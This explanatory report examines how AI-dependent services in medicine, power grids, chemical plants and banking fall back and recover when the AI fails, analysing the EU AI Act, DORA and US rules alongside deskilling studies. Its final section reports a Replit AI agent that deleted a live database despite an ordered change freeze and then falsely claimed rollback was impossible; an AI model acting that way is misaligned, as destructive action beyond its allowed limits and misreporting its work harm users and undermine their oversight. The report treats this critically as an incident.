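The t:slim X2 had a wiring fault in its alarm speaker. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice reports 59 injuries and no deaths from an error that stopped insulin delivery and left the pump unusable. In July 2025, about five months after FDA's warning about phone alerts, Tandem advised users to turn on notifications in its phone app as a backup. It also planned a software update that would detect speaker failure earlier and add persistent vibration alerts. Users still needed another way to take insulin, and Tandem had little control over whether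 they carried the supplies.

In some Omnipod 5 pods, a small tear in the tubing let insulin leak inside the device, sometimes without setting off an alarm. The glucose sensor still worked, but the system might respond to high readings by pumping more insulin, which could also leak. Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April 2026. The FDA told people with affected pods not to rely on alarms alone. A test that disconnected the sensor would not have exposed this fault, because the fault was in the tubing that delivered the insulin.

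These injury counts do not give a failure rate for any of the systems or show that people would be safer without automation. Manual treatment also causes dangerous highs and lows. The recall notices describe faults in wiring, tubing and ordinary software, and none identifies a machine-learning model as a cause. A company adding a trained model would still have to get those other parts right.

### Updates and rollback

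An update can break a fallback that worked when FDA reviewed it. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that could make a t:slim X2 pump shut down unexpectedly. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* reports that the company fixed the fault with a newer version. FDA advised users to charge the pump fully or nearly fully before going to sleep and to carry backup supplies.

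FDA lets companies have some updates to AI-enabled devices authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the company will test them and what effects they could have. A company with an authorised plan does not need a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). FDA issued the current final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. It replaced the December 2024 version, which Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) now marks as obsolete.

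FDA therefore reviews the plan, and the company checks each update against it. This could improve safety because the company can correct a model sooner, but FDA may not see the test results for an update before patients use it. American law allows the agency to require that a plan include notification if the device does not work as intended. FDA's broader draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, published in January 2025, recommends plans for monitoring performance after release. Monitoring can reveal a bad update, but the company still needs a way to withdraw it.

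A change control plan could include a rollback with a deadline, a named earlier version and a trigger such as a rise in low-glucose events. But the earlier version may have defects of its own, including ones that nobody has found yet. Rolling a Mobi back from version 7.9 to 7.7.0.1 in February 2025 would have avoided the fault in handling sensor gaps, but version 7.7.0.1 was one of those that could wrongly detect a failed vibration motor and stop the insulin. Tandem did not tell customers about the motor fault until October.

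Rolling back an insulin pump's software does not reverse a dose already given. If an update has caused the pump to deliver too much insulin, the patient needs sugar to offset it, possibly long before the earlier version finishes installing. Switching to the preset dose is quicker than a rollback, so a sensible plan would do that first and change the software afterwards. A company could test the whole sequence by installing a deliberately faulty update on a real pump connected to a simulated patient.

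### When the fallback is a clinician

If diagnostic software stops working, such as a program that marks possible fractures on X-rays, the fallback is a doctor reading the images unaided. Neither IEC 60601-1-10 nor FDA's closed-loop guidance covers such software, because it doesn't control a variable in the patient's body. The EU's single-fault provision for software applies, but the manufacturer can hardly demonstrate how well a hospital's staff, years after the sale, will read X-rays without its product.

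For certain image-reading software, FDA requires companies to show before sale that readers perform better with the program than without it. These studies measure unaided reading, but only as a baseline and usually among readers who have not come to rely on the program. The agency's closed-loop guidance lists skill degradation and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, among the hazards of automation. Both could also affect radiologists. In a Polish study, doctors found fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after they had become used to working with AI.

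The other problem is keeping enough staff to return to the old procedure. Suppose a breast-screening service has two doctors read each of 2,000 scans a week, then replaces the second reader with AI and halves its reading staff. If the AI fails, the remaining doctors can complete 2,000 readings a week, but the old procedure needs 4,000, so the service falls behind by 1,000 patients each week. A short delay may be acceptable in routine screening, but software that identifies strokes needs a replacement within minutes. The hospital, rather than the manufacturer, decides how many readers to keep, so rules for selling the software are unlikely to prevent a staff shortage.

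A hospital could test its own fallback by having doctors read one scan in 20 before they see the AI's answer. Patients would still get the benefit of the software, and the screening service would collect 100 unaided readings a week. But if about six women in 1,000 had cancer, a year of these readings would include only about 30 cancers. A fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80% would mean three more missed cancers, which could easily be chance. Mixing in old scans with known results would give the hospital a usable answer much sooner.

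## Stopping, oversight and backup under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on both the company that supplies an AI system and the organisation that uses it. A regulator could therefore ask a grid operator, as well as its supplier, what would happen if the AI stopped. For high-risk systems, the Act requires a way to stop the AI. It does not expressly require a working substitute for the AI, although its rules on risk management and testing arguably require one where a stop would be dangerous.

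The Act calls the supplier a provider and the user a deployer. A company that builds an AI system for its own use is also a provider, under the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under certain EU product laws. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

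### A way to stop, but not a substitute

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the Act's human oversight requirements. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand and monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and to intervene in the system or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

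Article 14 does not make clear whether the safe state must be that of the AI system or of the equipment it controls. Read literally, "the system" is the AI system, so a clean shutdown of the program would be enough. The better reading follows Kopetz in treating the safe state as a property of the equipment, because the article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a clean shutdown does not protect a worker standing under a suspended load. A stop button that leaves the equipment dangerous would then not meet the requirement, and a provider whose equipment has no safe stopped state would have to build more than a stop button.

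Article 14 covers the power to reverse an AI system's output, but contains no duty to undo the output's effects or compensate for them. Bank staff can reverse an AI's refusal of a loan by approving the loan. If an AI disconnects a district from the grid, staff can reconnect it, but this doesn't restore medicines that spoiled during the outage.

Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. It could therefore design the stop function and leave the deployer to arrange everything that happens after the system stops.

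Article 15(4) is the only one of these provisions that mentions a backup. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers "may" achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Redundancy is therefore one option among others, such as better training data or checks on inputs, and even a provider that chooses it does not have to include a backup. Recital 75 of the EU AI Act describes fail-safe plans as ways to interrupt operation safely when certain anomalies occur or the system operates outside set boundaries, so a provider that chose such a plan might still offer only a stop.

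Article 15(5) is worded a little more strongly on attacks. It requires, where appropriate, measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks such as the poisoning of training data. These measures would help to restore a compromised model, but they do not have to keep the service running in the meantime.

Once a system is in use, the remedies in Articles 20 and 26 either repair the AI or remove it. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a recall can mean taking an installed system out of service. If one provider disabled a faulty model at ten grid operators at once, all ten would need their fallbacks.

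Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may create an unacceptable risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The article makes no exception for deployers that cannot operate without the AI. A grid operator that depended on it would have to either break the law or cut off its customers. That risk gives operators a good reason to keep a fallback, but Article 26 doesn't require anyone to check beforehand that they have one.

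### The case for a stronger reading

Article 9 is the best basis for arguing that the Act can require proof of recovery. It requires providers to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the system goes on sale or into service, they must also test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. These tests must show that the system meets the Act's other technical requirements, including those in Articles 14 and 15.

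A provider therefore can't just describe a stop function in a manual. If Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state, Article 9 requires the provider to test that it does. Article 15(4) generally leaves backup optional. But if the provider's own analysis shows that losing the AI could endanger people, and that only an automatic backup or a trained crew would make that risk acceptable, the system must have that backup and the provider needs evidence that it works.

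I find no flaw in that chain of duties, but it has weak links.

The provider must address only risks it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it isn't responsible for how many dispatchers a grid operator employs. It can state in its instructions for use that the operator must keep a crew able to balance the grid by hand, and Article 26 would then require the operator to do so. But the provider has a commercial reason to avoid instructions that make its product expensive to use.

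The provider of an AI system for critical infrastructure also carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. The Act bars the sale of a system that fails the requirements, but no regulator examines the evidence first. An authority that later found the fallback inadequate could order changes or take the system off the market. The stronger reading is convincing where a stop would endanger people, but much weaker where a stop would only be costly or inconvenient.

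### An AI that balances a power grid

Suppose an island grid uses an AI to control batteries that supply 80 of the 1,000 megawatts its customers are using. Supply has to match demand from second to second, or the grid's frequency drifts from 50 hertz.

Lawyers could disagree about whether the balancing AI is high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises draft guidelines under which the AI must be a safety component that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, and its deployer must be an officially designated critical entity. AI that detects anomalies in load distribution or grid stability qualifies, but AI that forecasts demand to optimise the grid does not if other equipment handles the core safety functions. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that a system also counts as a safety component if its failure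 would endanger health, safety or property. The balancing AI has a good claim to qualify on that basis, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The exclusion for separately protected systems makes sense for preventing physical damage but not for maintaining service. Relays, for example, can save transformers by cutting off power to a city. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives disruption to social and economic life as one reason for treating these systems as high-risk, yet an operator with excellent relays and no way to balance its grid without the AI might fall outside the rules.

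Assume that the AI is high-risk and has a bare stop button, which cuts its commands and lets the batteries drop to zero. When supply falls short by *P* megawatts, the frequency initially falls at

50 × *P* / (2 × *H* × *S*) hertz per second.

Here *S* is the combined rating of the running generators in megawatts, and *H* is how many seconds the energy in their spinning parts could supply that output. If *P* is 80, *H* is 4 and *S* is 1,000, the frequency falls by 0.5 hertz per second. If relays start to disconnect customers at 49 hertz, they will act after about two seconds unless other plants respond first, which is too soon for any dispatcher to take over.

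A better design would have the batteries hold their last output after a stop. If evening demand is rising by 4 megawatts a minute and the ordinary generators have 60 megawatts in reserve, the staff have 15 minutes before the reserve runs out. The halt is reasonably safe for those 15 minutes, after which somebody or something else has to balance the grid.

| Duty | Who owes it | Would the bare stop button meet it? |
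|---|---|---|
| Halt in a safe state (Article 14) | Provider | No, because the stop could black out customers |
| Override or reverse an output (Article 14) | Provider | No, because staff can't correct one command without losing the rest |
| Resilience to faults (Article 15) | Provider | No, because the button does nothing to help the AI withstand a fault |
| Acceptable risk and testing before sale (Article 9) | Provider | No, and a proper test would expose the two-second problem |
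| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall (Article 20) | Provider | Partly, since it gives a way to disable an installed system |
| Competent overseers (Article 26) | Deployer | No, because this depends on staff and training |
| Suspend use (Article 26) | Deployer | Yes, even if customers lose power |

The hold-output design would meet the first duty on a generous reading. But Article 14 contains no rule on what must happen in the sixteenth minute. The provider would have to address that under Article 9 if it had identified a blackout as a danger to people, such as patients who use ventilators at home.

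The reporting rules may also miss a poor recovery. Providers must report serious incidents, and the definition in Osborne Clarke includes a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible". An eight-hour blackout is serious, but the operator can reverse it by restoring power. It would still be reportable if it led to a death, serious injury or serious damage to property. Otherwise, the authorities might never learn that a fallback meant to take 15 minutes had taken eight hours.

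### What the draft standards ask for

Harmonised standards are meant to turn these broad duties into detailed ones. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

The draft standard on human oversight was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for the transition to a safe state. The table of contents from DIN also lists reaction times, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The island grid, with its two-second limit, would be such a case. No heading covers running the service after the AI has stopped.

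CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, would require a test plan and verification of each measure that controls a risk, which could include a fallback. Under the draft's definition, verification can include document review as well as inspection and testing, so a provider might verify a manual fallback by checking that a procedure exists, without watching a crew carry it out. The draft would also require objective criteria for acceptable risk but let the provider set the levels.

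Work on robustness, the subject of Article 15(4), is further behind. In July 2026, the Luxembourg data sheet *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026) listed European drafts on oversight and risk management but none on robustness. DIN records that a project for a separate robustness standard began on 4 August 2026, less than 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. Until that work is finished, providers have no harmonised standard for deciding when resilience requires a backup.

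The interim guideline from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), treats redundancy and backup plans as a topic of their own, alongside resistance to errors. It advises that a system must be ready to interrupt its operation in a controlled manner when its robustness cannot be adequately guaranteed. That "must" is firmer than the Act's "may", but the guideline is not binding, and a controlled interruption still stops the system.

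One of AESIA's examples shows how robustness testing differs from recovery testing. An AI sorts reports into true and false. The testers take equal numbers of each, randomly change 5% of the words and check whether the AI's answers remain stable. This is a sensible way to find a fragile model, but it doesn't test what happens to the reports if the model fails anyway, such as whether staff could read them all by hand. AESIA's other main example is a staff-promotion system, so neither case involves equipment that might be dangerous to stop.

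### Delays and sector rules

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because the standards were not ready. According to Cooley (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as the grid AI, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

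Systems already in use on those dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. If a provider lawfully sold one copy of a grid AI to a private operator in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design in 2029 without meeting Article 14. The provider would also have a reason not to redesign the system, even to give it a better fallback.

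The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act, including Articles 9, 14, 15, 20 and 26, does not apply directly to machinery. Recital 42 of the Omnibus, quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, gives possible overlaps between the Act and the Machinery Regulation as the reason. The Commission must instead add AI-related health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Whether the maker of a factory robot has to prove that a fallback works will depend on how the Commission writes those requirements.

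The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A. Cooley lists them among the products whose duties start in August 2028, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) names only machinery as moving out. But the Commission can limit particular duties for Section A products if sector law protects people at least as well. The amended Act gives it until 2 August 2027 to specify where. It could decide, for example, that the single-fault rules for an insulin pump make part of Article 15 unnecessary. That might be an improvement, since a pump that simply halts overnight is not in a safe state.

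### Agents built on general-purpose models

Whether an AI agent falls under the high-risk rules depends on its intended purpose, however capable the underlying model is. An agent that books business travel is not high-risk, but the same agent could become high-risk if a company put it in charge of the island's batteries. The provider defines the intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so it can keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk category by excluding such uses there.

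Under Article 25, a deployer that ignores the exclusion and changes an agent's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The grid operator would have to meet Articles 9, 14 and 15 for a model that another company trained and could replace at any time. The original developer must normally supply information and technical access, but not if it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. The operator could still test the fallback, because it controls the batteries and employs the dispatchers, but working out which model failures to test for would be much harder.

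Agents also make the safe halt harder to define. An agent might send a schedule to the batteries, start a script on another computer and ask a second agent to adjust the generators. Stopping the first agent would leave the script and the second agent running. To meet Article 14, the provider would have to make the stop reach everything the agent had set in motion, or show that those processes were safe to leave alone.

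According to Cooley, if one company or corporate group makes both the general-purpose model and the agent, only the Commission's AI Office can supervise the agent, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and finance. Orrick adds that the office will receive serious-incident reports for these systems and can inspect providers remotely or on site. If a different company builds a grid agent on the same model, a national authority supervises it. Two agents with the same model and the same untested fallback could therefore have different regulators. The makers of the models also have separate duties under the Act.

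## Running essential services without the AI

When a grid operator, a hospital or a bank switches off a faulty AI, people still need electricity, treatment and access to their money. The EU AI Act gives staff the means to stop a high-risk system, but a person or another system then has to do its work. One proposal would require operators to show that they can run for 72 hours without AI.

### The 72-hour test

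The proposal is most detailed for chemical plants. The operator first lists the triggers that end the AI's control. Some concern the AI itself, such as corrupted sensor data or settings that start to oscillate after its changes. Others concern the plant, such as a confirmed gas leak or a pressure close to the point where the independent shutdown system would act. Staff can also use their judgement to end the AI's control when its recommendations don't fit the instrument readings or when they suspect tampering. In each case, the AI immediately loses control of the plant and is either limited to giving advice or switched off.

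Console operators may stop the AI on their own authority, without waiting for a remote AI team. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, operators phoned to ask whether they could stop it. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off and whether to shut the unit down if conditions don't improve. Security staff investigate the AI but can't veto an urgent safety decision.

The crew then has a time limit for reaching stable manual control, such as 30 minutes to bring the unit within its prescribed limits. In a drill, they keep the ordinary control screens, alarms, emergency stops and written procedures, but lose the AI's suggested settings, alarm filtering and maintenance forecasts. Managers record how long the crew takes, how many errors it makes and what share of the staff has taken part in a drill.

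Engineers restore the AI in stages. They first find the cause of the failure, check the data and the model, and approve the restart as a formal change to the plant. The AI then only gives advice for a period, while the crew runs the unit and compares its own decisions with the AI's. Manual control costs money every day, so a company will be tempted to cut this stage short unless it has set the length in advance.

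A 72-hour test can reveal problems that a one-hour drill would miss, although the figure of 72 doesn't come from any calculation. The test covers nine eight-hour shifts, so night crews have to cope too, not just the day crew that wrote the procedure. It also gives a backlog time to build. Suppose a bank's AI clears 20,000 alerts about suspicious payments a day, and its 100 analysts can each check 48 a day. Customers might hardly notice the first hour without the AI, but after 72 hours, 45,600 alerts would be waiting. The bank could check only the largest payments and release the rest, but it would need to decide in advance how much fraud to let through.

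### Why the test may get harder to pass

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton and colleagues compare the spread of AI through infrastructure with utilities' move onto the internet, which began in the 1990s. Those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think the stakes are higher this time, because the failure of an AI control system could cut off power or water.

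Pendleton and colleagues make recommendations for federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies. They draw on established practice for introducing new technology into critical systems and on a year of research. They also argue that AI investment has enough momentum to bear the cost of making AI resilient. That is a reasonable argument for spending the money early, though it doesn't settle which measures are worth funding.

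The paper also points out that the grid increasingly needs AI, while AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator relied on a remote AI to plan how to restore power, a long blackout could cut the connection to the AI just when the operator needed the plan. A drill that switched off the AI but left the power and network on would not prepare the crew for this, so they would need to practise without any of the three.

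### Whether people can take over

A Polish colonoscopy study is the best-known evidence that professionals may get worse at working unaided. A colonoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

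The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the loss could be slight or more than a third of the original rate.

The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and the centres' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the AI on. Hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. The mix of patients changed too, although the result held after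 the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as would be expected if some of those high rates had been due to luck.

With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. They may have become less attentive in all their work, or changes in patients and workload may explain the fall in both groups, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. These were rare, so the study could have missed a sizeable change.

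A later Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in each phase.

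| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group had a statistically significant change between the first phase and the last, but this does not prove that they kept their skills. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining ordinary experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

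Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once the AI is gone. For a hospital planning its fallback, the Polish study is closer to the first days of an outage, when staff would still be used to the AI. But almost half of the Polish doctors' examinations after the AI arrived were unaided, so doctors in a hospital that never switched it off would have less practice and might do worse.

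The evidence is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI, the Polish study, and treats its result as an early signal. Neither colonoscopy study shows how quickly a crew could take over a chemical unit. A plant operator has to work out what the process is doing while it keeps changing, whereas a colonoscopist starts afresh with each patient. No study has yet measured the loss of manual skill across petrochemical plants that use AI.

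Operators could collect some of that evidence by measuring unaided performance before introducing the AI. Without this baseline, a drill may show that the crew coped but not whether its performance has declined. A hospital would need about 820 examinations before and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged only 42 each in the first period, so a hospital could test a department this way but not an individual doctor.

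### Whether anyone is left to take over

A successful drill also goes out of date as people leave. If a fifth of a plant's operators leave each year, only about half of those who took part will still be there after three years. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that training and career pipelines could collapse if governments or employers assume that permanent automation is imminent, and calls for a reserve of workers who can do essential jobs. These workers would need regular practice on current equipment, since someone who last ran a unit six years ago may not know its new controls.

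Some public bodies already lack the staff to supervise their AI, according to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Doing the AI's work by hand usually takes more people than checking it, so an agency without enough staff to check its AI would probably fail a 72-hour test for the same function.

### What existing rules can block

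The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers AI as part of a firm's information technology. Firms must test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after a substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions. Firms that use outside services to support these functions also need an exit plan for moving the work to another supplier or in-house without disrupting their business. They must test the exit plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

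This is close to a duty to demonstrate recovery, but it isn't a condition for deployment, because a bank can switch on a new AI without a supervisor first approving its tests. Supervisors can act against a firm that breaks the rules. As a last resort, they can make firms suspend their use of a service from a technology supplier that the EU has designated as critical.

A bank could pass a recovery test by restoring its AI from a backup within an hour and still not know whether it could operate without AI. Strelczuk, in *From AI Regulation to Resilience Practice*, advises continuity managers to find out whether a non-AI fallback exists. He also points out that a failing AI may stay available while its output gets worse, so firms need thresholds for declaring an incident. A recovery time that a firm set for its own system may become unrealistic once the system depends on another company's model.

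The US rule with the most power to keep an AI out of service, memorandum M-25-21, covers only federal agencies. The White House budget office issued it in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment and assess its impact. Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order* summarises the human-oversight practice for healthcare, which includes fail-safe mechanisms to reduce the risk of significant harm.

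FedScoop reported that agencies had a year to document these practices and halt uses that did not comply. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary, adds that an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements but must make the waiver public. The memorandum therefore makes these practices a condition of using AI, except where they are waived. However, its fail-safe requirement protects against harm from the AI, so an agency could meet it with software that stops cleanly but leaves thousands of benefit claims unprocessed.

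Agencies can also exempt AI uses from the conditions for deployment. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a new provision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, even for prohibited uses. For other uses, the conditions may not apply in the first place. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that the federal personnel agency considers AI that helps evaluate job applicants likely to fall outside the category that needs closer risk management.

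The industrial-control guidance that the US cyber agency CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 covers a return to manual control, but it is voluntary. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, binds private operators but requires much less. An operator that lets AI control critical infrastructure must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. The duty arises after deployment, so a company can comply without ever testing whether it can operate with the AI switched off.

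| Rule | Recovery measures | Can it block deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Yearly recovery tests, and tested exit plans for important outside services | No advance approval, but supervisors can act later |
| M-25-21 | Testing before deployment, and a fail-safe where practicable | Yes, unless the agency grants a waiver |
| CISA and partners' guidance | A recommended route back to manual or traditional control | No |
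| Montana law | A risk management policy | No, because the duty follows deployment |

No rule in the table requires a private utility to prove that it can supply customers without an AI before it starts using one. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an American industry group, argues that keeping operations running should become a central aim of AI security policy. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. The coalition consulted nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the cybersecurity community.

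### Losing the supplier

A service can also lose access to a fault-free AI if the supplier's data centre goes down. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that such disruptions could cause failures across other critical systems. Sandle's *When banking AI meets cloud failure* (2026) argues that a bank's AI must remain under control when the infrastructure around it fails, however accurate the model is.

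Hiring a second supplier helps less if both suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company. Suppose each supplier is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for about 30 seconds a year. If a fifth of each supplier's downtime came from outages at the shared cloud company, they would be down together for about an hour and three-quarters, roughly 200 times as long. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for stress tests of AI infrastructure to ensure that the failure of one component does not spread. A hospital could start by asking both its suppliers where their models run.

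Most outages of this kind are short. *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* (Marcus, 2026) describes a November when Microsoft Outlook failed for about 24 hours and separate disruptions hit United Airlines and US air traffic. Marcus suspects AI contributed to the wider run of failures, but none was clearly a case of a service losing its AI supplier. A hospital that could run without AI for 72 hours would get through an AI outage as long as Outlook's.

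It would not get through the permanent loss of a supplier. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude models from the AI developer Anthropic, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use the models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. The Pentagon's designation still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

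In such a case the model still works, but restarting it or restoring an earlier version doesn't help because the customer is no longer allowed to use it. The customer needs an exit plan like the one DORA requires. A six-month phase-out lets the old model keep running while staff install and test another. If the order took effect at once and replacement took 90 days, a crew that could run the service without the AI for three days would leave 87 days uncovered.

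The replacement also needs its own recovery tests. A new model will make different mistakes, so the thresholds used to detect trouble in the old one may not work for it. An operator could find some of these problems early by sending a small share of its routine work to a second supplier's model, provided that supplier doesn't depend on the first.

### Objections to drills

Drills cost money, though the cost of running without the AI may be modest. Two 72-hour drills a year would take up 1.6% of the year. At Yokkaichi, where manual control uses about two-thirds more steam than the AI, they would raise the plant's annual steam use by about 1.1%. Overtime, trainers and lost production might well cost more than the extra steam. The benefit of each extra drill probably differs between sectors, so a single national schedule would be hard to justify.

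Drills can also be dangerous. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 began during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the reactor's cooling pumps until the backup generators started. Operators can reduce the risk by practising on a simulator first, choosing a quiet period, and setting limits at which they will abandon the exercise. The independent shutdown system should stay active throughout. A simulator alone isn't enough, because it may leave out problems such as a missing password or a colleague who doesn't answer the phone.

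In medicine, patients may get worse care while the AI is off. The Polish centres could switch theirs off on certain days because examinations with and without AI were both part of routine practice. The Norwegian figures give a rough idea of how much worse care might be. Inexperienced doctors found polyps in 7.6 more examinations per 100 with the AI than before it. If they worked unaided in one examination out of 20, they would find polyps in about four fewer patients per 1,000. The trial found no significant benefit from the AI for experienced doctors, so unaided practice might make little or no difference to their patients.

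Some functions have no manual version, but their fallback can be a simpler automatic system. No dispatcher can balance an island grid in two seconds, and no team of analysts can check every card payment while the customer waits at the till. If the AI failed, the grid could switch to a basic automatic controller, and the bank could use fixed spending limits until the AI returned. A 72-hour test that required human control would rule out AI in these functions, including systems safer than anything people could run. The test should instead measure whether the simpler system keeps the service within agreed limits, and whether staff can manage the customers it turns away.

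Sometimes the AI provides a service that nobody offered locally before. Suppose a rural clinic with no radiologist uses AI to read X-rays, so patients no longer have to travel to a city hospital. Requiring the clinic to read scans without the AI for 72 hours would prevent it from using the AI at all and leave patients worse off. Sending urgent cases to the city would be an adequate fallback, as long as the hospital could still take them. If the hospital cut its radiology staff because the clinic no longer sent it patients, the clinic would need to test the fallback again.

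## Undoing the actions of software agents

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building on Replit, a service that writes software from a user's instructions. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, with little or no approval of each step. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. After the deletion, the agent wrote that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his posts in the AI Incident Database.

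The damage was limited. Heise reports that the data was real but the app was only a demonstration, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. A way to recover the data had existed all along. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's own description of its rollback feature, which covers "any database changes". But a person had to start the rollback, and the agent had just given Lemkin false information, so a less persistent customer might have given up on the data.

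Replit had used one database for previews, testing and live use, so the agent's experiments could reach real data. Fortune (2025) reported that the company then began to separate these uses and intended to add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to SaaStr, the agent now has access to Replit's documentation so that it can suggest a rollback when one would help. Customers can also switch on daily backups, but Replit says it archives a database after 24 hours without use and skips the backups until someone connects again, so a customer may not have a copy for every day.

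### Backups within the agent's reach

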